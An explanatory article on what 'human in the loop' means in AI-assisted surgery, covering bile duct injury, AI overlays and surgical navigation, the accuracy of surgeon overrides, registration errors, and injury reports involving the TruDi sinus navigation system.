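# "Human in the loop" in AI-assisted surgery and what it requires of the surgeon

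## What "human in the loop" means in an operating theatre

"Human in the loop" means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output takes effect only after a person has approved it. In surgery, that person is the surgeon. Software can estimate the risk of an operation, plan it, show the position of an instrument, colour the anatomy on the screen and, in experiments, move a robot. The usual safety rule for all these uses is that the surgeon keeps final decision authority, meaning the right and duty to accept, change or reject any AI output.

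*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026), a review of 134 studies, traces the idea of a human in the loop to the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s, when Norbert Wiener argued that people need a way to observe an automatic system and act on what they see. The review distinguishes this from a looser arrangement, human on the loop, in which the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it.

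If a machine closes a metal clip across a duct only after the surgeon confirms the spot, the surgeon is in the loop. If it closes the clip by itself while the surgeon watches with a hand on the stop button, the surgeon is on the loop. A surgeon who needs a second to react is not supervising a clip that closes in half a second, even if the arrangement is called supervision. Lazaros and colleagues describe watching an on-the-loop system as optional, but it cannot be optional during an operation. They write that where the potential for harm is high, a person usually has to be in the loop or at least set the system's goals and limits.

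### Gallbladder removal and the bile duct

The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver that stores bile. A short tube, the cystic duct, connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine. Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder because of gallstones. In a laparoscopic cholecystectomy, they pass long instruments and a camera through small incisions in the abdomen and work from the picture on a screen. They clip and cut the cystic duct and the cystic artery, then free the gallbladder from the liver, and they must leave the main bile duct intact.

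Surgeons occasionally cut the main bile duct while removing a gallbladder. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) puts major bile duct injury at about 0.15 to 0.36% of operations, or roughly one in 670 to one in 280. Estimates that include lesser injuries and bile leaks range from 0.4 to 1.5%. Injured patients can develop sepsis or a narrowed duct, may need repeated operations, and are more likely to die.

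An analysis of 252 bile duct injuries, which Cosma and colleagues cite, found that a visual illusion was the primary cause in 97% of them, so clumsiness is seldom the main reason. Typically the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct, or the common hepatic duct just above it, for the cystic duct, and then dissects and cuts accordingly. Inflammation, scarring, bleeding, smoke, pulling too hard on the gallbladder and a poor camera angle all make the illusion more likely. This is a problem for any rule that relies on the surgeon's approval, because the surgeon who approves the cut has misread the anatomy and may feel no doubt about it.

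The standard precaution is the critical view of safety, a set of three anatomical conditions that the surgeon confirms before cutting any structure. The surgeon must clear the hepatocystic triangle, the space between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the underside of the liver. The surgeon must also separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver and see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder.

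In practice, surgeons do not always obtain the full view. Cosma and colleagues cite video studies that found incomplete views, patchy records and disagreement among assessors, especially over whether the triangle was clear. When the gallbladder is badly inflamed, the full view may be impossible to obtain or unsafe to attempt. The disagreement also affects AI models, because developers train and test them on labels that surgeons supply.

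### What the software hands the surgeon

AI can enter this operation, or any other, at several points. What it produces determines what the surgeon is really approving.

| AI output | What the surgeon approves | Time to decide | Can the surgeon undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate or plan before the operation | Whether to operate, and how | Usually hours to weeks | Yes, until the operation begins |
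| Position of an instrument on the scans | Each movement that relies on the position | Seconds to minutes, with the option of stopping to check | The display, yes; a hole or cut in the wrong place, often not |
| Overlay or warning during the operation | The next cut, clip or stroke | Seconds, or longer if the surgeon pauses | The display, yes; a severed duct needs repair |
| Movement by a robot that acts on its own | The step in advance, or nothing unless something looks wrong | Possibly less than a second | Only if the robot stops before it does harm |

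Reviewing an AI-generated plan comes closest to the textbook meaning of human in the loop. A surgeon can check a risk estimate against the patient's records, ask a colleague, or discard the plan before anything happens to the patient. Planning software is increasingly common in orthopaedics and in brain operations that depend on reaching an exact point, according to a King's College London review, *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026). Some products are also used during the operation. Albany Med's *First to Use AI-Powered Surgical System to Refine Complex Brain Surgery* describes how the Stealth AXiS system, made by the device company Medtronic, uses AI to map nerve pathways in the brain and then provides image guidance during surgery.

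That guidance is a form of surgical navigation, which shows where an instrument is on the patient's scans. Spine surgeons can wear a version of it, the xvision headset, which projects the patient's spinal anatomy into their view. The American College of Surgeons describes it as reportedly the first augmented-reality guidance system cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. All navigation depends on registration, the alignment of the scans with the patient's body. If the patient shifts and the system does not correct for it, the screen keeps showing an exact but incorrect position. The surgeon accepts each position by moving the instrument, without being asked to approve it.

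Overlays are colours, lines or labels that software draws on the live image of the operation. In June 2026 Kapil Sahnan, a bowel surgeon in London, used a Japanese system named Eureka that colours nerves and connective tissue as the surgeon works. London North West University Healthcare NHS Trust's *Eureka moment for surgeon* describes the operation, a bowel resection, and Hello Rayo's *New AI tool which colour-codes the body during live surgery* reports that it was the system's first use outside Japan. In gallbladder removal, an overlay might tint the cystic duct one colour and the main bile duct another. The surgeon sees the tint before anyone has approved it, and approves it, if at all, by making the next cut.

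A surgeon overrides an AI system by rejecting or correcting its output, but this disagreement can be hard to see. Overriding a plan leaves a trace because the document has to be changed, whereas a surgeon can override an overlay just by cutting somewhere else. A surgeon may also treat the absence of a warning as information, but there is nothing on the screen to reject. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, or to miss what the system did not flag.

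Surgical robots are less independent than the word "robot" suggests. In ordinary robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms copy those movements inside the patient. The robot may scale the movements down or filter out a tremor, but it does not choose where to cut. The review *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* calls such robots passive tools for handling instruments. Some robots do carry out a step by themselves, but the review's examples of autonomous surgery come from experiments on pigs and pig tissue. A hospital that advertises robotic surgery is therefore usually offering an operation in which a person makes every movement, and there may be no AI output to approve.

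### Authority, control and responsibility

Calling the surgeon "in the loop" means that the surgeon has the authority to decide, the control to change what happens, and responsibility for it afterwards.

Authority, control and responsibility can be divided between people even without a computer. When a consultant supervises a trainee, the consultant has the authority to call a halt, but the trainee is holding the scissors and has the control. If the trainee cuts the bile duct before the consultant can speak, the consultant may still be held responsible. A surgeon watching a robot act on its own is in much the same position as that consultant. With an overlay, by contrast, the surgeon fully controls the instrument but not which duct the software colours, and may have no way of finding out why it coloured that one.

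*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* holds that the surgeon, or in some situations the anaesthetist, is still ultimately responsible for the patient's safety. It also expects authority to become less clear. If the whole team can see what the software recommends, and a decision follows from that recommendation, people may be unsure who is in charge. A surgeon could then be held responsible for decisions over which he or she had less say than before. An assurance about one of the three therefore doesn't cover the others, and public statements tend to address only one at a time.

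### How much of this is in use in 2026

Most surgeons seem not to use AI while operating. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 surgeons and trainees from 19 countries. In this group, 79.2% had never used an AI tool during surgery, and one person used such tools often. Yet 86.8% agreed that AI assistance could improve surgical performance, and 75.5% said they would be confident relying on a clinically validated tool.

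The respondents also looked at still images from robotic operations on the oesophagus and rated five functions from 1 to 5. Anatomy recognition scored highest (4.57), followed by detection of structures at risk (4.45). Decision guidance scored 3.51 and recognition of the current step of the operation 3.36. These surgeons would apparently rather have help seeing the anatomy than advice on what to do, which fits what is known about bile duct injuries.

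Badaloni and colleagues' sample is small and probably over-represents people interested in new techniques, because they began recruiting at a single course on minimally invasive surgery in Utrecht and asked participants to pass the survey on to their teams. *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level*, a survey of 55 surgeons, found opinion more divided. Asked to rank four possible additions to surgical robots, 36.4% put AI guidance first and 30.9% put it last. But they were ranking what they wanted most, and a surgeon can think AI is useful and still prefer a more comfortable console.

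Research on AI for gallbladder removal is well ahead of its use in practice. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on AI that recognises anatomy or assesses safety in this operation. Twenty-four had not gone beyond offline or internal testing, and eight had tested a model on later cases or on data from other hospitals. Six had shown that a system could run during real operations. Only one followed a system after its introduction, and it measured how surgeons worked rather than patient outcomes. None showed a reduction in bile duct injuries.

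The case that drew most of the headlines was a brain operation at University College London Hospitals, which announced on 27 August 2026 that its surgeons had removed a tumour with live AI assistance. The patient, Rhys Hibbert, had an 11 mm growth on his pituitary gland, a marble-sized gland at the base of the brain, close to the carotid arteries and optic nerves. Hani Marcus and Danyal Khan operated through his nose, using an endoscope (a thin camera). The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* reports that the operation took place in May. According to a University College London statement reprinted by Human Progress, the software analysed the live video instead of earlier scans and highlighted critical structures.

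Iraola Iribarren (2026), in *World-first*, described this as brain surgery "guided live by artificial intelligence". The surgical team's accounts are more modest. According to an article that Marcus co-wrote for The Pituitary Foundation, a patients' charity, the AI picture appears on a separate display from the normal video and indicates how confident the model is. It is off until the surgeon turns it on with a foot pedal. The team's preprint on its first six patients, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, calls the system an educational adjunct on a secondary monitor. A trial registration from the same hospital, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), puts the output on tablets for trainees and nurses, not in front of the lead surgeon. That trial was planned to start in June, however, so the registration may not cover Hibbert's operation.

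The surgeons could have done the whole operation from the ordinary picture, and what the software drew could affect the patient only through their hands. They were not approving AI outputs one by one. The Next Web reports the hospital's assurance that the team was in full control throughout, and a legal commentary on Mondaq adds that the surgeon remained responsible. Both claims are plausible for a display that the surgeon can switch off with one foot, but they would be of little use in judging a system that the surgeon could not do without.

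The claim of a "first" is also somewhat too broad. The preprint itself notes earlier trials of live AI in general surgery, and Albany Med also claims a world first, for using an AI-driven platform in complex brain surgery, likewise on a pituitary tumour. The new element in London appears to be software that recognises anatomy from live video during brain surgery.

*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* provides some evidence from simulation on whether the AI helped. It reports a randomised trial by the same research programme in which 19 neurosurgeons removed tumours from realistic models, once with the AI and once without. The mean score for technical skill was 19.79 with the AI and 17.32 without. Trainees accounted for the gain, while the four experts scored about the same either way. The surgeons also rated their workload higher with the AI, at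 26.42 compared with 22.26.

There is less evidence from patients. The preprint reports that the system worked in four of the six cases and failed before surgery in the other two because of a recurring reboot fault. The article for The Pituitary Foundation counts six successful uses, perhaps because it includes later operations. Both report no AI-related complications and no significant distraction of the surgeon, but with so few patients this is weak evidence about rare injuries, and the study was not designed to show a benefit. Hormone results and hospital stays were broadly similar to those of earlier patients who had conventional surgery. Hibbert's sight improved, but surgeons remove such tumours to relieve pressure on the optic nerves, and we cannot tell from one patient what the software added.

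## Why the surgeon's final say is expected to make AI safer, more accurate and more human-centred

Professional bodies broadly agree that a doctor should have final authority over AI, but few define what that involves. The clearest definition is in the World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). Under its "physician-in-the-loop" principle, a licensed physician "must review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect a patient's care. The association adopted the statement at its October 2025 meeting in Porto, where it also withdrew its *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019).

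Taken literally, the definition is very demanding because it requires a physician to review every output. It suits a plan better than an overlay, which the surgeon sees before anyone can approve it. The association also accepts that AI may work independently on specific, well-defined tasks as long as humans remain accountable, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The American College of Surgeons uses looser wording in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Surgery*, saying that AI must augment surgical skill and decision-making and is "not a replacement for clinical judgement". The College does not specify there whether a surgeon has to review each output. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a column in the College's June *Bulletin*, Jacobs (2026) asks for safety standards and clear accountability like those in aviation. He does not propose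 a final-say rule, and he writes for himself, not for the College. The American Medical Association also adopted policies in June to keep AI under physician oversight (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026).

Prokar Dasgupta, the urological surgeon who led the King's College London work on *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, said in the journal's press release, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery—if regulatory questions addressed*, that "human surgeons must continue to be the chief decision-makers." He wants software to present its findings according to each team member's role, so that the chain of authority stays clear. But he and his colleagues also warn that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-maker may ignore other people's concerns, sometimes with catastrophic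 results, so a nurse who notices that the software's findings conflict with the surgeon's judgement must still be able to speak up.

Some support for the principle comes from a sense of fairness. In *AI in the OR*, Congdon (2026) quotes a surgeon who said that the surgeon ultimately bears responsibility, and it seems unfair to blame people for decisions they could not make. Fairness is a reason to give surgeons authority, but it does not show that their patients will do better. To show that, supporters make separate arguments about safety, accuracy and human-centredness, each of which relies on an assumption.

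### Safety: a second check

AI systems make mistakes, and a surgeon who reviews each suggestion before acting on it has a chance to catch them. This works well only if the surgeon and the AI tend to misread different cases. Suppose each misreads one case in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in about one case in a hundred, but if they misread the same cases, both will be wrong in one case in ten and the surgeon's check may catch nothing.

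Some simple algebra shows how much a check is worth. Let *e* be the probability that a suggestion is wrong, *d* the probability that the surgeon rejects a wrong suggestion, and *f* the probability that the surgeon rejects a right one. Then:

wrong share of accepted suggestions = e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

The numerator is the chance that a suggestion is wrong and the surgeon accepts it. The denominator is the chance that the surgeon accepts a suggestion, right or wrong.

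In an invented example, 10% of the AI's suggestions are wrong (*e* = 0.10), and the surgeon rejects 90% of the wrong ones (*d* = 0.90) and 10% of the right ones (*f* = 0.10). Out of 1,000 suggestions, the surgeon rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 820 accepted suggestions, of which 10 are wrong, or about 1.2%, compared with 10% without the review.

The table compares this surgeon with others, again using invented figures for 1,000 suggestions.

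| What the surgeon does | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Rejects 90% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| Rejects half of each | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Rejects 42% of wrong suggestions and 10% of right ones | 58 | 810 | 6.7% |

When *d* equals *f*, the review does not improve accuracy. A surgeon who rejects half of all suggestions, right or wrong, may look vigilant, but the remaining suggestions are wrong just as often as before. If *f* is higher than *d*, the review makes the remaining suggestions less accurate. This could happen if a surgeon has mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct and therefore rejects correct labels and accepts ones that repeat the mistake.

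A hospital can therefore learn very little from the number of overrides. It needs to know *d* and *f* separately, so it has to record the AI's suggestions and the surgeon's decisions, then find out which suggestions were right. The World Medical Association asks for part of this, namely a way to track AI recommendations against final clinical decisions.

The last row of the table shows what can happen when the same conditions mislead both the surgeon and the AI. Blood, smoke and inflammation mislead surgeons and probably also cause errors in a model that uses the same camera picture, although this is an inference and not a measured result. Suppose that the AI makes 1,000 suggestions, and that 20 of the 800 made with a clear view are wrong, as are 80 of the 200 made with a poor view. The surgeon rejects 90% of the wrong suggestions when the view is clear but only 30% when it is poor. The surgeon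 therefore accepts 2 wrong suggestions with a clear view and 56 with a poor one, where they make up about a third of all the suggestions accepted.

A badly designed test could miss this. If researchers planted false labels at random among the same 1,000 images, most would fall on clear images, and the surgeon would catch 78% of the false labels. The formula would then give an error rate of 2.6%, when the real rate is 6.7%. The test has to measure how often the surgeon catches the mistakes that this particular AI makes.

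There is some evidence from surgical planning that AI and surgeons struggle with the same cases. To repair an aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery, surgeons often line the artery with a tube that they size from a scan. Pasquetti, Pasqui and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in 3D Aortic CTA Segmentation for Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Management*, write that clots, heavy calcium deposits and complex anatomy make it hard for people to outline the artery correctly. Experts also disagree about where the edges are, which can affect the size of tube they choose. Pasquetti and colleagues want experts to supervise AI that draws these outlines, but the experts' own outlines are also least reliable on the most difficult scans.

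AI also tends to do worse on hard cases, at least in orthopaedics. Yapıcı (2026), in *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, reviewed 73 papers and found that software was good at detecting fractures and taking measurements but did less well on complex or unusual cases. The two reviews make a shared cause plausible but don't prove it, because one is about people reading scans of arteries and the other is about software reading mostly scans of bones and joints.

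The formula also leaves out what the surgeon does after rejecting a suggestion. In the first example, the surgeon rejected 90 correct suggestions. Clearing more tissue and looking again after such a rejection mainly takes a few extra minutes, but making a cut that the AI correctly warned against may sever a duct. When there are only two options, rejecting a correct suggestion means taking the wrong option, so all 90 rejections are mistakes. Together with the 10 wrong suggestions that the surgeon accepted, they make 100 mistakes in 1,000, as many as if the surgeon had accepted everything.

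Spine surgery may show how a surgeon's final say can reduce accuracy. Surgeons anchor rods to the spine with pedicle screws, and some use a robot to guide the screws. Peregrin (2026), in *AI Is “Rewiring” Neurosurgery Through Clinical Decision Support*, reports that surgeons new to these robots switched to manual methods in 7 to 17% of cases. Peregrin also cites misplacement rates of 30 to 55% for traditional methods and a study in which robotic placement succeeded 90% of the time. These figures come from different studies, so they are not a fair comparison, and the neurosurgeon Michael Fehlings cautions in the article that the technique still lacks high-quality validation. But if the robot is more accurate, a surgeon who abandons it when its guidance is sound returns to a method that fails more often.

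### Accuracy: what the model was not given

The surgeon may have information about the patient that the AI lacks. Software that labels ducts from a camera image usually has no access to the patient's notes. It cannot detect that the tissue feels unusually hard, or that an earlier operation has left the anatomy out of place. If the patient has a rare arrangement of ducts, the surgeon may have seen it on a scan before the operation.

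The shortage of training data for surgical AI supports this argument. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* reports that developers have trained models on too few cases, often only dozens, for them to work reliably elsewhere. Few hospitals collect data during operations, and those that do collect mostly endoscopic video. Data from a few dozen patients may not include an anatomical variation that an experienced surgeon has seen several times.

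A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. Yapıcı describes research in which AI seemed to predict hip fractures but was relying on facts about the patient and the health system. Such a model may fail at another hospital where those facts differ. A surgeon can discount the prediction if they know about this problem, but they can't detect it from the prediction alone.

The argument assumes that the surgeon has the missing knowledge and overrules the AI when it matters. Peter Nakaji, a brain surgeon in Arizona, gives a reason to doubt the first assumption. He told Peregrin that surgeons have to keep switching their attention between their own view, the navigation screen and the signals from nerve monitoring, because nobody can watch everything at once. He hopes that AI will monitor all of it. If it does, it may sometimes detect something the surgeon has not noticed.

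Nakaji also hopes that AI will help surgeons who lack experience of a difficult operation to perform as if they had it. This would greatly benefit patients whose surgeon rarely sees their condition. But a surgeon who depends on the AI for experience is poorly placed to recognise its mistakes, so the accuracy argument is most convincing for experts, who probably need the help least.

### Do people and AI do better together?

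Supporters of the final-say rule often assume that a person working with AI will do better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments from 74 papers. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the analysis in October 2024 (MIT Sloan, *Humans and AI*, 2024). The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they involved earlier AI systems, and few of the participants were surgeons.

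Every experiment measured how well people, the AI and the two together performed. Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that they could compare tasks scored in different ways. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect.

On average, people did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger in decisions between fixed options (*g* = −0.27).

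Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they could see the AI's answers, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and the AI again scored 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the algebra above, because a person who cannot tell a fake review from a real one will reject good suggestions nearly as readily as bad ones.

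These findings bear on surgery because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the human–AI systems. Telling people how confident the AI was and explaining its answer are popular remedies, but neither made a significant difference on average. The pituitary display in London, which indicates the model's confidence, may work better than the displays in these experiments, but its designers cannot assume so. Deciding in advance which parts of a task the AI will do and which the person will do might help, but only three of the experiments tried this, too few to tell.

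The averages may not apply directly to surgery. The participants ranged from doctors to students and people doing online piecework, and the results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular system. Vaccaro and colleagues could also include only tasks that the AI could do alone. Software that colours nerves cannot remove a tumour, so for most surgical AI the practical choice is between a surgeon with the software and one without it. On that comparison, the pooled results favour using the AI.

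When software can make a judgement by itself, such as choosing the size of an implant or the path of a screw, the surgeon's final say may lower accuracy if the software is better at that judgement. Hospitals would need to find out whether the surgeon or the software is better at each task, and check again as the software improves.

### Human-centredness: someone to weigh and explain

A hospital might still want the surgeon to decide in such a case, because patients care about more than accuracy. Yapıcı expects the clinician to combine the AI's output with the patient's values. Many surgical decisions depend on which risks the patient is willing to take, and for what benefit.

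A lumbar laminectomy removes bone from the lower spine to relieve pressure on the nerves. Peregrin describes a study of 3,000 patients who had this operation at the Cleveland Clinic. More than half improved meaningfully, and modelling suggested that AI-guided decisions could raise the success rate above 75%. Even if that figure, which is a projection and not a trial result, is correct, somebody still has to ask whether this patient cares about the predicted improvement. A patient who can no longer walk to the shops may gladly accept the risks, while one who looks after a disabled husband may prefer living with the pain to spending weeks recovering.

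Patients also want someone they can question. Jacobs, who has had major surgery himself, recalls being reassured when his surgeon answered his questions clearly on the morning rounds. *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* reports that participants expected their surgeon to oversee decisions and step in if necessary, even if a robot carried out the surgical steps. All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present.

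This argument assumes that surgeons weigh the patient's aims when they exercise their final say, but surgeons also have their own habits and interests. Nakaji notes three main approaches to an acoustic neuroma, a tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. Surgeons often specialise in the one or two they find most comfortable, sometimes in preference to other valid options. Jacobs cites a study that found an association between industry payments and greater use of robotic surgery, though this does not prove that the money changed anyone's decision. Still, a surgeon may overrule the AI for reasons unrelated to the patient, and software that lists all the reasonable approaches could give the patient a wider choice.

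The surgeon must also be able to give reasons for a decision, such as why it was safe to cut a duct. Checking the anatomy provides those reasons, but a surgeon who relied on the overlay can say only that the software had coloured the duct as the cystic duct. The World Medical Association wants users to be able to understand what an AI system recommends, and it calls for extra safeguards in life-and-death decisions where a full explanation is impossible.

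The patient is usually unconscious during the operation, so the surgeon has to know beforehand what the patient would want. Jacobs worries that shift-based care, with several surgeons seeing the same patient, is weakening the relationship between surgeon and patient. The surgeon with the final say in the operating theatre may not be the one who heard what the patient hoped for.

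## Noticing that the AI is wrong

To catch an AI system's mistake, a surgeon needs to know where the system tends to fail and have information that does not depend on it. The surgeon also needs to be paying attention when the mistake appears and have time to react before doing something irreversible. A surgeon who lacks any of these may never see a reason to reject an output, even with full authority to do so.

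The AI's mistakes are easier to notice when the surgeon can see the tissue. If software colours what it takes to be a nerve on the camera picture, the surgeon can switch the colour off, clean the lens, move the tissue aside and look again. This check is always available, but it is not fully independent, because smoke or blood spoils the same picture for both the surgeon and the software.

Surgical navigation is most useful where the surgeon cannot see. A spine surgeon may use it to steer a screw through bone, and a sinus surgeon to learn how close an instrument is to an artery behind a thin wall. Neither can check the reading by looking at the target, so they must use other information, such as a new X-ray or the position of a visible landmark.

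### How registration goes wrong

A navigation system holds a scan of the patient and tracks the instrument in the room. To draw the instrument on the scan, the software needs a rule for converting positions on one into positions on the other. In rigid registration, the simplest kind, the rule is a rotation (R) followed by a shift (t):

position on the patient = R × position on the scan + t

The software finds R and t by matching points it can locate on both the scan and the patient, such as markers fixed to the skull. It chooses the values that leave the smallest gaps between the matched points. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* explains that these gaps are a common measure of accuracy, but that the error at the surgical target is more clinically relevant.

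The markers can fit well even when the tumour is out of place. If the rotation is wrong by 2°, a marker 1 cm from the centre of rotation moves by only a third of a millimetre, but a tumour 10 cm from the centre ends up about 3.5 mm out of place.

Some alignment errors arise at the start. In manual registration, the user moves, turns and resizes the virtual picture until it fits the patient's head, which *Intra-operative applications of augmented reality in glioma surgery* describes as slow and prone to human error. In other cases, the alignment is good at first but worsens because the patient moves or someone knocks the tracking equipment. The brain also changes shape during an operation, especially as the surgeon removes a tumour. Rigid registration cannot represent this change because it only rotates and shifts the image, yet *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated*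 (2019) notes that it was still the clinical standard.

Another method, 2D/3D registration, matches X-rays taken during the operation to a three-dimensional scan. The software simulates X-rays from the scan in many positions and looks for the position that best matches the real image, but it sometimes settles on the wrong one.

Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) write in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that even sophisticated systems commonly produce registration errors larger than is clinically acceptable. Surgeons can often compensate for a slight misalignment, but robots typically carry out the plan without independently checking the registration, so an unnoticed error can result in a misplaced screw or implant. Software could check the registration, but one automated method that the review discusses failed in more than 6% of cases,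 even in the narrow application it was designed for.

Surgeons routinely check the system by touching a recognisable landmark, such as a corner of bone, with the tip of a tracked instrument and seeing whether the screen shows the tip there. Brain surgeons can also project outlines from the scan into the microscope view and compare them with the real anatomy. *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* reports such comparisons with edges of bone in 85 cases and with blood vessels on the brain's surface in 242. In *Comparison of manual and semi-automatic registration in augmented reality image-guided liver surgery*, surgeons performing keyhole operations compared the liver's left edge and the visible part of the bile duct with the overlaid model.

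A landmark check tests the alignment at only one place and one moment. The surface of the brain may match the scan even when deeper tissue has moved, and a check before the first cut is weak evidence of alignment an hour later. If the landmark does not match, the surgeon may be unable to tell whether the registration is wrong or the tissue has moved. Repeating the registration may correct a misalignment, but if the tissue has changed shape, the old scan is no longer a reliable guide to that area.

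An overlay can also look well aligned and be wrong. In *Evaluation of augmented reality guidance for glenoid pin placement*, a study of shoulder replacement, an investigator aligned an overlay ten times and was satisfied each time without refining it, but the mean error was 4.32 mm. Most of the error was along the axis between the side of the body and its midline. Without that axis, the mean error was 1.29 mm. A surgeon looks into the shoulder socket roughly along the same axis, so the overlay was probably at the wrong depth, which is hard to see from that angle.

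### Can people see a misalignment?

In *Visualization in 2D/3D registration matters for assuring technology-assisted image-guided surgery*, Cho, Grupp and colleagues (2023) at Johns Hopkins University tested how well 22 participants could judge 2D/3D registration, using simulated misalignments on 12 X-ray images of the pelvis. They compared a neutral display with one that guided attention and one that suggested which features should correspond. Participants did better than chance with all three, but the results were discouraging, as the highest accuracy was 65.1% when the same cut-off applied to every display and 70.4% when each display had its own.

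Participants at a desk might not have cared enough, so Cho, Wu and colleagues repeated the task in more realistic surroundings in *Feeling the Stakes*, using X-rays of a single vertebra. They recruited 21 volunteers at a university and analysed the results of 18. Nine worked in an office and nine in a mock operating theatre, where a robot arm simulated inserting a needle whenever the volunteer accepted an alignment.

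Compared with the volunteers in the office, those in the theatre felt that their decisions had more impact, and they clicked about twice as often to inspect the images (an average of 11.0 clicks against 5.5). But their accuracy was only slightly higher, at 73% against 70%, a difference well within what chance could produce. With nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

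In the mock theatre, sensitivity was 0.70 and specificity 0.77. Cho and colleagues do not state which answer they counted as positive, so the share of bad alignments that the volunteers accepted could be either 30% or 23%. After each acceptance, the robot moved. The probability of rejecting a wrong output, *d* in the earlier algebra, was therefore either 0.70 or 0.77.

In *Misjudging the Machine*, Cho, Taylor and Unberath tracked participants' eyes during a registration task. More fixations (pauses of the gaze on a point) were associated with smaller errors of judgement (*p* = 0.016). This correlation does not establish that telling surgeons to look around more would help.

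Another possibility is to give the person a second AI system that checks the registration. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, trained one on X-rays of the pelvis from five cadavers. It classed an alignment as acceptable if the mean error was below 2 mm, and it was right 76% of the time. Five people with engineering backgrounds then judged 12 alignments in each condition. Cho and colleagues weighted the results to reflect how often the AI was right and wrong in practice:

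| Who judged the alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 54.7% |
| People shown the AI's verdict | 71% |
| People shown the verdict and an explanation | 68.1% |
| AI alone | 76% |

The participants did well when the AI was right but often failed to recognise and override its mistakes. They trusted the AI more when its verdicts came with explanations, but their accuracy was slightly lower. The explanations included a heat map of the image regions that had most influenced the verdict and an indication of whether the model was certain.

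Even the 71% score is about what a person would have got by rejecting every alignment without looking, because about 72% of the alignments in the full test set were unacceptable. Rejecting every alignment would also have made the navigation useless. The study had only five participants, so none of the differences between conditions is firm, and surgeons who know the anatomy may do better than engineers. Still, *Mini-review on human-centered assurance* also concludes from the group's earlier work that better pictures alone do not make human checking reliable.

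Radiotherapy offers a more encouraging example, though the task is different. *Clinical validation of the normalized mutual information method* describes a step-by-step visual check of the alignment between CT and MR scans of patients with brain tumours. Observers detected all 24 deliberate shifts and 16 of 17 deliberate rotations, but they also reported 28 errors that did not exist, mostly of 1 mm or 1°. After some practice, an inexperienced person took 5 to 10 minutes to do the check. The observers had two complete three-dimensional scans and a fixed procedure, whereas a surgeon checking 2D/3D registration works from a flat image while the patient is under anaesthetic.

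A navigation system could help by showing the uncertainty of its estimates for each part of the picture. Researchers have built such displays for brain tumour surgery, according to Cho and colleagues' review. The displays are useful only if error tends to be larger where uncertainty is higher, which is the question in the title of *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated*. If the worst errors occur where the displayed uncertainty is low, the display would direct the surgeon's attention away from them.

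### The TruDi sinus navigation system

Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, February 2026). The system helps ear, nose and throat surgeons locate their instruments inside a patient's head. In 2021 its supplier Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system.

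In the roughly three years that TruDi was on the market before AI was added, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury. After the addition, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One patient reportedly leaked fluid from around the brain through the nose. In another case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

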